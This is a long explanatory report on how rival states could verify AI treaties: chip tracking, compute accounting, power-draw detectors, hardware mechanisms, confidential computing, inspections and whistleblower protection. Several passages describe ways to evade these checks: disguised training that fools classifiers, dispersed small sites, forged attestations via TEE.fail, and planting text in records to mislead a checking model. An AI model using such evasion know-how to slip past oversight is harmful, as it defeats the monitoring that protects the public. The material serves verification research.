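Besides TSMC, the supply chain depends on three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and on one, ASML, that makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. This concentration makes new chips fairly easy to follow but does little to help find those already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to small known companies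 and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips, though it wasn't intended to cover smaller sites.

### From a chip count to a checked record

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two rival states could check each other. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. Their procedure has roughly five steps and can be used without sharing that view.

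1. The verifier locates the chips.
2. The verifier counts them and works out what they could do together.
3. The operator records every job the chips run.
4. The verifier compares the records with the operator's declaration and with the chips' total capacity.
5. The verifier re-runs a random sample of the recorded jobs.

For the first step, Scher and Thiergart would follow chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and developers are getting better at making many separate sites work as one. Inspectors could visit a declared site, count its chips and install cameras to show that none leave. This needs no new technology, but inspectors need the host's permission to enter.

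A chip could also prove its location by answering messages from several servers whose positions are known. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The method fails if something other than the chip replies, so each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem.

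The count tells the verifier how long a forbidden training run would take:

time = operations / (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

The table assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip (about what an H100 achieves on 16-bit numbers) and 40% utilisation, as in the earlier calculation for cloud providers.

| Chips | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
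| 1,000 | 289 days | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

If the agreement sets its limit at 10²⁶ operations, inspectors could reasonably ignore an isolated site with 1,000 chips. If the limit is 10²⁵, the operator of that site could exceed it within a year. An operator with 100,000 chips could exceed it between two weekly inspections.

The third and fourth steps amount to bookkeeping, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator has to explain enough of its chips' time to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

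A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32% of the total, so the operator could rule out such a run by accounting for a little more than 68% of its chips' time. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations, it would have to account for about 97%. The operator also needs records of idle time and ordinary scientific computing. The authority must also add up the unexplained time across sites, because ten such sites that each left 3.2% unexplained would together have enough time for 10²⁶ operations.

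### Re-running a sample of the work

Records of computing use are weak evidence if the operator can fabricate them. Training records are difficult to fabricate because training a saved copy of the model on the next batch of data should produce the next saved copy. A verifier can repeat a short part of the training and check whether the result matches.

If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier re-runs *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

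1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, re-running a sample of 300 will find at least one false record about 95% of the time. If 0.1% are false, the same sample will find one only 26% of the time, and the verifier would need to re-run about 3,000 records to reach 95%.

A large violation is easier to find because it needs many false records. Suppose the 100,000-chip site divides its 90 days into 216,000 records of 1,000 chip-hours each. To hide a run of 10²⁶ operations, the operator would have to falsify about 32% of them, and re-running the work in eight records chosen at random would expose the violation 95% of the time. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, the same chance of detection would require re-running 92 records, which would take about 0.04% of the site's computing time. The computing time needed for these checks is therefore unlikely to prevent a treaty.

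The calculation depends on conditions that are harder to meet. The verifier must choose the sample after the operator has committed to its records, and must give large jobs a proportionately larger chance of selection. Each re-run must also reliably expose a false record. If it does so only half the time, 300 re-runs have a 78% chance of finding at least one of the 1%.

Even an honest re-run may not match the original results exactly, because chips round numbers as they calculate, and doing the same sums in a different order can give slightly different results. The verifier must allow for these differences without leaving room for a false record. Baker and colleagues list how to test for code and data designed to get past partial re-runs among the unsolved research problems. Re-running also needs a computer that both sides trust with the developer's model and data, which Scher and Thiergart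 call "a tall order".

### Six layers of evidence

No single source of evidence is likely to satisfy a suspicious government. After interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification for rules on activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. In a full version of the scheme, each layer could verify compliance alone, so a flaw in one would not ruin the whole scheme.

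1. **Security features in the chips.** The chips keep a protected log of the software they load and the work they do. This gives the most detailed evidence, but the verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and operators may have to replace insecure chips.
2. **Network taps.** Devices on the connections between chips intercept the data that passes, so that a checker can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing machines. The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips.
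3. **Analog sensors.** Meters outside the chips measure physical quantities such as power. A separate trusted cluster re-runs some declared work, and the verifier checks whether all the declared work adds up to the activity that the meters recorded.
4. **Whistleblower programmes.** Governments could soon give employees a protected and narrowly defined way to report violations.
5. **Interviews.** Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. Better lie detection might help, but governments could easily abuse it.
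6. **National intelligence.** States use informants, intercepted communications and hacking. They don't need the other side's consent, but they may be unable to show third parties the evidence without revealing how they got it.

Layers of verification are much more effective together when their failures are independent. If three layers each missed 30% of violations and their failures were unrelated, fewer than 3% of violations would escape all three. Whistleblowing and interviews are not fully independent, because a state that can intimidate its engineers can weaken both. Power meters and intelligence reports are less likely to share a cause of failure.

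*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a version of the second layer for traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier records the time and a hash of all this traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. The verifier can therefore keep the hashes instead of the traffic. At a later audit, the operator must show that its declared jobs correspond to the hashed traffic. This could reveal undeclared work inside a known cluster, but it can't find a second cluster elsewhere or establish whether the declared work was allowed.

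Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expect that operators will be able to get round the chip features, taps and sensors until substantial research and testing has been done. For now, a government that wanted verification would have to rely mostly on people.

### What power measurements reveal

Several studies in 2026 tested whether a verifier could tell what chips are doing from the electricity they use. This method would suit an agreement that lets a state run finished models freely but restricts large training runs.

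Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to distinguish ML training from other workloads using readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected nine readings a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads, including disguised ones. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the method needs hardware that stops the operator from altering them.

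An outside probe avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

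The researchers then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. When the classifier had no examples of the disguise in question, it detected at least 99% of the training under three of them and 48–88% under the fourth. An extra rule written specifically for the fourth disguise raised that figure to at least 98%, but this is weaker evidence that the method would detect a new disguise. The researchers also tested only one chip, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

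A treaty inspector might have to measure the power use of a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied a detector for this case in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), using simulated data because real measurements at this scale are proprietary. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their combined power use rises and falls about once a second. The detector looks for this rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down.

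When the simulated operator did not try to hide, the detector found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Under the most effective disguise tested, it detected only 27% of five-minute periods, but over a full day it caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary electricity meter that records consumption every 15 or 30 minutes would be no use.

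The simulation may overstate how well the detector works. Its model of training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real power data. Other machinery that draws power in a similar rhythm could also set off the detector. The October results are a reason to put a suitable meter on a real data centre, and a treaty shouldn't rely on the 96% figure until somebody has done so.

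In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) presented a detector that learns the pattern of current drawn by declared work and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU running a small language model. The detector found all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

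The detector depends on the recordings that define normal work. When Kimpson left some permitted work out of them entirely, the detector raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which is at least an obvious failure. With another incomplete set of recordings, it missed all 188 episodes it should have detected but raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Kimpson recommends testing the detector regularly with known training. The working version flagged 100% of such a test and the faulty one 0.17%. Inspectors would also need recordings from several days, because a detector that used recordings from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

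All these methods identify the kind of work. Measuring its amount is harder, because a meter records energy, not operations. In another October study, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy per operation on an A100 varied about 25-fold, depending mostly on the number format. They calculated how much hidden work a power reading would leave room for. In simplified form:

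largest hidden work = energy the declaration can't pin down / lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

A power meter alone is very weak evidence of how much computing took place. In the worst case, the upper bound was 116% of the work the chip could do in its declared number format, and the real maximum is at least 41%. The upper bound can exceed 100% because some formats run faster than others.

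The upper bound fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also re-run the declared work and observe the conditions it ran under. That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough at a large site. At full speed, 100,000 chips like those in the earlier example could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the A100 result applied to them, 5.9% would be about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

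### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose verifiers check 10,000 jobs, ten of which are hidden training, and the detector catches all ten but wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It raises 10 correct alarms and about 300 false ones, so only about 3% of its alarms are correct. The false-alarm rate in this example is illustrative, but it is close to the 3.06% that Rahman and Tajdari measured on ordinary workloads.

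The calculation is the same as for the welfare software's flags, except that only one job in a thousand breaks the rules, compared with the 5–10% of claims that were wrong. When violations are this rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If that rate fell from 3% to 0.1%, there would be about 10 false alarms and half of all alarms would be correct. Raising the detection rate couldn't help, since the detector in the example already catches every violation.

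Constant monitoring makes false alarms a bigger problem. A detector that judges every five-minute period separately makes 288 judgements a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise about three false alarms a day at each site. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Monitoring them all would produce roughly 1,000 to 3,800 false alarms a day. This is why Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from a whole day before deciding. At their target rate of 0.1% per run, the same sites would produce about one false alarm a day or fewer.

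An alarm is therefore a poor basis for an accusation. Kimpson's November detector shows only that a chip is doing something undeclared, and it was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. He compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself establish a breach. The sensible next step is to ask for the records of that period and re-run them. Officials should agree on this routine before the first alarm, because a government that learns of one from the press may feel it has to respond publicly.

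### Hardware built for verification

Verifiers could avoid much of this guesswork if the hardware itself produced trustworthy evidence. Software could also provide such evidence in principle, using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might prove that it had followed an agreed training procedure without showing anyone the model. But such methods remain "egregiously expensive" for AI, according to the Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*.

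The best-known hardware design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed for agreements between several countries. A small secure processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. In some versions, the enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

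Other mechanisms are more limited. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers chips that report their location and how many other chips they are connected to. An authority could use the number of connections to check that an operator hadn't assembled a larger cluster than it declared. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also describes tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors that engineers could add to existing machines. These devices can't show what the chips are calculating.

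Experts disagree widely about whether any of this could work between hostile states. The board received estimates ranging from "total impossibility" to reaching production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars.

Much of the disagreement is probably about which opponent the checks must withstand. Protecting chips against a company that wants to save money is much easier than protecting them against a state that owns the building they are in, can spend years taking chips apart, and may have influence over the factory. Both sides would have to inspect the design and the software for backdoors, then find a way to confirm that the factory had built what they inspected. Baker and colleagues list this last task, comparing a finished chip with its design, as an open research problem.

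Timing is another difficulty. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Building verification into the chip takes longer. A forum post, *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination with respect*, estimates that Nvidia could not ship such a chip before its 2028 generation, even if the design were ready and Nvidia accepted the changes immediately. The post notes that about a year passed between the release of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the first models trained on them. Treaty verifiers might therefore have to wait until 2029 for useful evidence from built-in hardware, and older chips would remain in use.

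*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assessed 20 mechanisms. It found that most of those that are ready help with monitoring or routine administration, while those a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches, are still in research and development.

Off-switches also raise a political problem, because whoever controls one could shut down another country's hospitals along with its laboratories. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action, but that might not satisfy governments that already distrust imported chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors and argued publicly against building kill switches into chips. A verification device would have to be developed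 through a process that both governments could inspect from the beginning.

### Sites that are too small to find

Trustworthy hardware can't report on undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals concentrate on controlling known chips. They think enforcement would break down first at hidden sites.

One automated classifier for satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips uses about 1 megawatt and can be cooled by ordinary commercial equipment, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Concealment makes sites even harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten say verifiers can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. However, their estimate of 10 megawatts as the detection threshold rests on a single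 public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

How much this matters depends on the limit. The proposals that include a strict training limit put it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁷ operations needs 100,000 chips for 289 days and would be very hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only 100 chips for the same time, and these would fit in one container.

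An operator could also spread a larger training run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate what this would cost with clusters each no more powerful than 16 H100s. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ operations, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. The training would also be inefficient, with the 10²⁶ run producing a model only about as good as one trained in a single data centre with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

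These figures suggest that the danger is greatest in the middle of the range. The 10²⁶ case needs about 4,700 clusters. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of giving the operation away, the chance of discovery would be about 99%. For the 34 clusters needed in the 10²⁵ case, it would be about 3%. The true chance per cluster is unknown, but the difference between the two cases would remain large for any small figure.

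Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, examining companies' accounts and requiring operators to register clusters by their total memory as well as their speed. Most of these measures focus on purchases and people instead of buildings. They would work best if they started before the chips were sold.

Each year, better algorithms make it possible to do dangerous work at smaller sites. At the rates of progress considered earlier, within about one to two years 10,000 chips would be able to do in a month what now takes 100,000. A site with 10,000 chips is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Verifiers would therefore gain more from registering chips now than from waiting for better ways to find them.

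Inference causes a different problem, because most agreements would allow it. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run. This looks practical with modest changes to current technology. MIRI's *Summary* of their work also proposes chips that can only run finished models. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI warns that a determined state might still manage to train on them.

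The line between training and inference has become less clear. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce large numbers of answers, so much of the computing in this training is inference. A rule that restricted only the learning step would leave a growing part of AI development unchecked.

Running a finished model can also be dangerous, for instance if somebody uses thousands of copies to carry out cyberattacks. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that many inference sites, each too small to detect, may together use as much compute as one frontier deployment. Verifiers could watch a closed model more easily if its developer kept the weights in a few secure data centres. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model on chips that no verifier monitors. For such cases, *Beyond Training* falls back on controlling the chips themselves, which would again require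 verifiers to know where the chips are.

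## Inspecting sites without exposing secrets

Once verifiers know where the chips are, inspectors have to check them on site. An inspector who sees enough to confirm what a data centre is doing may also see a model's weights, its training code or military work. Accusations of AI theft already complicate talks between the United States and China, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Each government would therefore have reason to suspect the other's inspectors.

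Governments that can't solve this problem may limit an agreement to what they can check from outside. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive verification. An AI agreement could similarly limit the size of data centres but not what happens inside them.

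### An inspection step by step

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI wrote one of the most detailed procedures so far, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow clusters larger than 16 H100 chips only at monitored sites. They acknowledge that few governments would accept those limits today, but a milder agreement could use the same procedure.

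An inspection starts with declarations. Baker and colleagues propose that owners declare their large clusters and users declare what they ran on them. The list of sites is the less sensitive of the two, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A full declaration of use would include weights, data and code, so developers would submit it only through systems that keep the contents hidden.

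Inspectors would monitor declared sites routinely, and a government could request a challenge inspection of a site it suspected. Under the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council, and no country has to accept more than 20 a year. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a public accusation that turns out to be wrong is embarrassing.

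The host then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The host couldn't remove much hardware unseen in a day, because Nvidia's 72-chip racks weigh about 1.4 tonnes each, or about 190 tonnes for 10,000 chips. But it could easily remove software. Sending out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. A surprise visit can therefore confirm which chips are present, but it can't establish what they did last week unless protected records already exist.

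Both the host and the government that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors. Baker and colleagues would also have the host's staff escort them throughout, as in nuclear arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access let the host remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers during an inspection. Logging off the computers would defeat an AI inspection. A workable version for AI might let inspectors count racks and trace cables while the screens are off, and learn about the workload only through devices both sides have agreed on.

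The MIRI draft allows for less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, since an intelligence agency could own computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100s for reasons unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues recognise that other countries might find this unfair. A government that wanted to cheat would also know to put the forbidden work at these sites.

Inspectors could usefully visit a data centre during construction, before there are any secrets to protect. Nuclear inspectors check a facility's design at this stage to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

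Inspectors then take measurements, mostly with the meters and re-runs described earlier. They could read the devices' logs on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, so the devices would need no outside connection. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors report only what is relevant to the agreement. But the treaty's technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered, so a data-centre owner in India or France would in effect be reporting to two foreign intelligence services.

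Finally, the parties have to resolve any doubts. A government that receives a query would acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unconvincing, Baker and colleagues suggest a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks on the part in question, and then a temporary shutdown of the cluster. Starting with the mildest step lets an honest operator clear up a mistake before facing the harsher ones.

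Physical inspection is ready to use now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous coverage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear sites between visits with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

### What carries over from nuclear inspections

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes. Krawec considered how complex each tool would be, whether it needed several countries' co-operation, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon it could start, and gave three worked examples different ratings.

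| IAEA tool | Nuclear use | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Software collects news, research, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. | A public database of model releases, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High, because nobody has to give permission |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | States report more than they have to, or more often. | Developers publish summaries of compute use, incidents and the results of adversarial tests. | Medium, because companies have to be willing |
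| Physical Inventory Listing | A facility itemises all its nuclear material. | A data centre confidentially lists its chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. | Low, because it needs a central body that can demand the list |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement of how easily each tool could start, not how much it would catch. The database would miss anything unpublished, while counting the chips would expose a false inventory fairly easily. Listing chips isn't technically difficult, but the inventory is rated low because no international body can require it. A national government could require one at home much sooner.

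Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing three kinds of information: what states report, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including open sources. A data-centre operator might declare 20,000 chips when shipping records show 30,000 delivered. The mismatch would not prove a violation, but inspectors could use it to decide where to count chips.

Inspectors can count and seal chips much as they do uranium, so the comparison with nuclear material works best for hardware. It works badly for models because they can be copied, as described earlier, and it has several other limits.

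- **Traces:** nuclear inspectors can wipe surfaces for particles that reveal past enrichment. A chip that has finished a forbidden training run looks like any other chip.
- **Quantities:** the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and physics keeps that figure fairly stable. The compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve.
- **Secrets:** an inspector who measures reactor fuel can't carry off the ability to make it. An inspector who copies the weights has the model.
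- **Who is inspected:** most IAEA inspections take place in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. Inspectors of frontier AI would mainly have to enter the United States and China.

Because of the last difference, the US-Soviet missile treaties may be a closer precedent than the IAEA. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stationed outside former missile factories could weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly measure its power, heat and network traffic from the perimeter. Scher and colleagues expect verifiers would also need some equipment or people inside.

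### Letting inspectors learn only the answer

Confidential computing is the most developed way to test a model without seeing it. It uses a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, which even the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to read. If an inspector had 500 secret questions about biological weapons and a developer had secret weights, a test could work like this:

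1. Both sides review the program that will put the questions to the model and calculate a score.
2. The hardware produces a signed report, called an attestation, of which chips and software are running.
3. Each side checks the attestation and then releases the key to its own encrypted data.
4. The program runs while the hardware keeps the data encrypted in memory.
5. Only the score comes out, with a signature linking it to the agreed program.

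The test hides the weights from the inspector and the questions from the developer, but it still needs a separate check that these are the weights the developer actually uses.

Confidential computing now works on systems that can handle large AI models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up that also encrypts data passing between the main processor and the AI chips, and between the AI chips themselves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from confidential computing at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. The UK AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software.

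Some checks need judgement as well as a score, for example whether training records show work on weapons. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running a generative model inside the protected hardware to examine private material. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar "Evaluation Bot" that could read secrets and report only a harmless conclusion. But the examining model could make mistakes, and a developer could plant text in the records to mislead it.

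Limiting the program's output protects weights better than it protects ideas. A pass or fail result is one bit of information, so 1,000 such results reveal at most 1,000 bits, while the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example contains 16 trillion bits. But the answers to a few well-chosen questions could reveal which training method a developer uses. Both sides therefore have to agree on what the program may check as well as how much it may reveal.

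Writers in both the United States and China find this kind of technology attractive. An article in Lawfare argues that the two countries could use computation on private data to verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, who writes for Tsinghua University's security centre, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. Cryptography can do this for some claims, such as that nobody has altered a log, but zero-knowledge proofs still take too much computation to cover a whole frontier training run.

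### When the attacker is a government

The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that confidential computing is unlikely to keep secrets from every state. Companies mostly use it to protect a customer's data from a cloud provider, but in an international inspection, the government under suspicion may control the building, and its engineers could open the machines.

The security record of confidential-computing and related hardware isn't reassuring so far. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. In October 2025, university researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to intercept data passing between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys that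 sign attestations, and an attacker with those keys could make an unprotected machine appear protected. The attack requires physical access, which a host government would have.

A forged attestation would do more damage than a leak, because inspectors would accept false results. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even without a flaw, the parties must trust whoever holds the signing keys. Neither China nor the United States has much reason to trust a chipmaker from the other country, such as Nvidia or Huawei, to vouch for data centres there.

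A neutral data centre would rely less on the chips' own protections. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers. The inspected side controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so that secrets can go in but only agreed results can come out. Somebody could still bribe a guard, though developers already run that risk in their own data centres.

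Such a centre could be small. Re-running the 92 records in the earlier example of a site with 100,000 chips would occupy about 43 chips for 90 days, though holding a trillion-parameter model and its training state in memory might take a few hundred. The harder part would be persuading a developer to send its weights there. Putting the centre next to the developer's site might help, because the weights would not have to cross a border.

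The parties could also jointly examine the measuring equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that everyone use the same simple, published designs. The site's owner would scan the devices for hidden functions and take a random sample apart, while the inspectors would use sealed cases to detect tampering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a single gateway device where the data centre connects to the outside world. Two rival governments could examine one gateway far more thoroughly than thousands of AI chips, but the device is only a schematic design so far.

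### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a violation that no device has recorded. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If a government confined the work to 20 people, the chance would fall to 18%, and probably lower because the government would pick loyal people. Automation could also reduce the number of people who know what a developer is doing.

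*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends a central office for the AI industry that would receive and investigate tips and offer incentives such as money or protection. An international office could also deter cheating by making discovery more likely. Such a programme can include financial rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did when it awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Rewards are more awkward across borders, and Scher and colleagues leave them out of their draft because governments might see them as payment for betraying one's country.

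The first difficulty is reaching the office safely. Encrypting a message gives little protection if the state has compromised the sender's computer or is watching their home. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a nearby building that the verifier controls. All visits would last equally long, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the time spent inside. Employees could read the parts of the developer's declaration that concern their own work and say whether those parts are accurate. The two sides would agree on the questions beforehand so that the interview doesn't become a search for trade secrets.

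Whistleblowers also need protection after they report. The MIRI draft would ban retaliation against them and their families, cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from reporting violations, and require member states to offer asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear treaties contain no such protection. They think the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment or an additional agreement to make clear that it covers AI whistleblowers. Precedents for taking in people with sensitive knowledge include a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

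A promise of asylum is of little use to someone who can't leave the country, and a government hiding a forbidden project would probably watch its engineers at the airport. The draft also lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, which could frighten an honest witness into silence. Scher and Thiergart's earlier proposal handled this better by calling for interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety.

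Tips can be mistaken or malicious too, especially if there is a reward. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the allegation. A tip would therefore be most useful for choosing which site to inspect.

### Three approaches to verification between the US and China

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and colleagues, whose twelve authors include Chinese and American researchers. The paper describes three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, oversight relies on people such as auditors and inspectors, proof on evidence that a checker can test without trusting whoever supplied it, and infrastructure on chips, meters and data centres.

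Each approach can make up for weaknesses in the others. Inspectors can confirm that a sealed meter is still connected, the meter can keep recording after they leave, and a proof can show that nobody has altered its readings. A government worried about spies may prefer proofs and infrastructure to inspectors, but people still have to check that the equipment is genuine.

Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon any of this could work, because the methods vary in maturity and finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. Joint tests on a published model in an ordinary data centre would put few secrets at risk. Trying to break the equipment would be more awkward, because each side's best attacks might be ones its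 intelligence agencies wanted to keep secret.

### Verifiers without frontier developers

Choosing inspectors from countries with less to gain from the secrets can also reduce suspicion. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, proposes Australia. A country with frontier developers might go easy on its own companies or use an inspection to spy on their rivals. Australia has no frontier models, so it has no such companies to favour and no frontier programme that would benefit from stolen methods.

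Australia also has experience of verifying treaties. In 1996, when a single state could block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in negotiations, Australia rescued it by taking the text to the UN General Assembly. It hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. Australia has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, so it could also test power meters under real conditions and design verification into new buildings.

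The Lowy Institute article concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally because of its alliance with the United States. Australia also has no institution responsible for AI verification. The office that handles nuclear and chemical safeguards has no mandate for AI, and the AI Safety Institute, which has A$29.9 million over four years, has no explicit mandate for verification.

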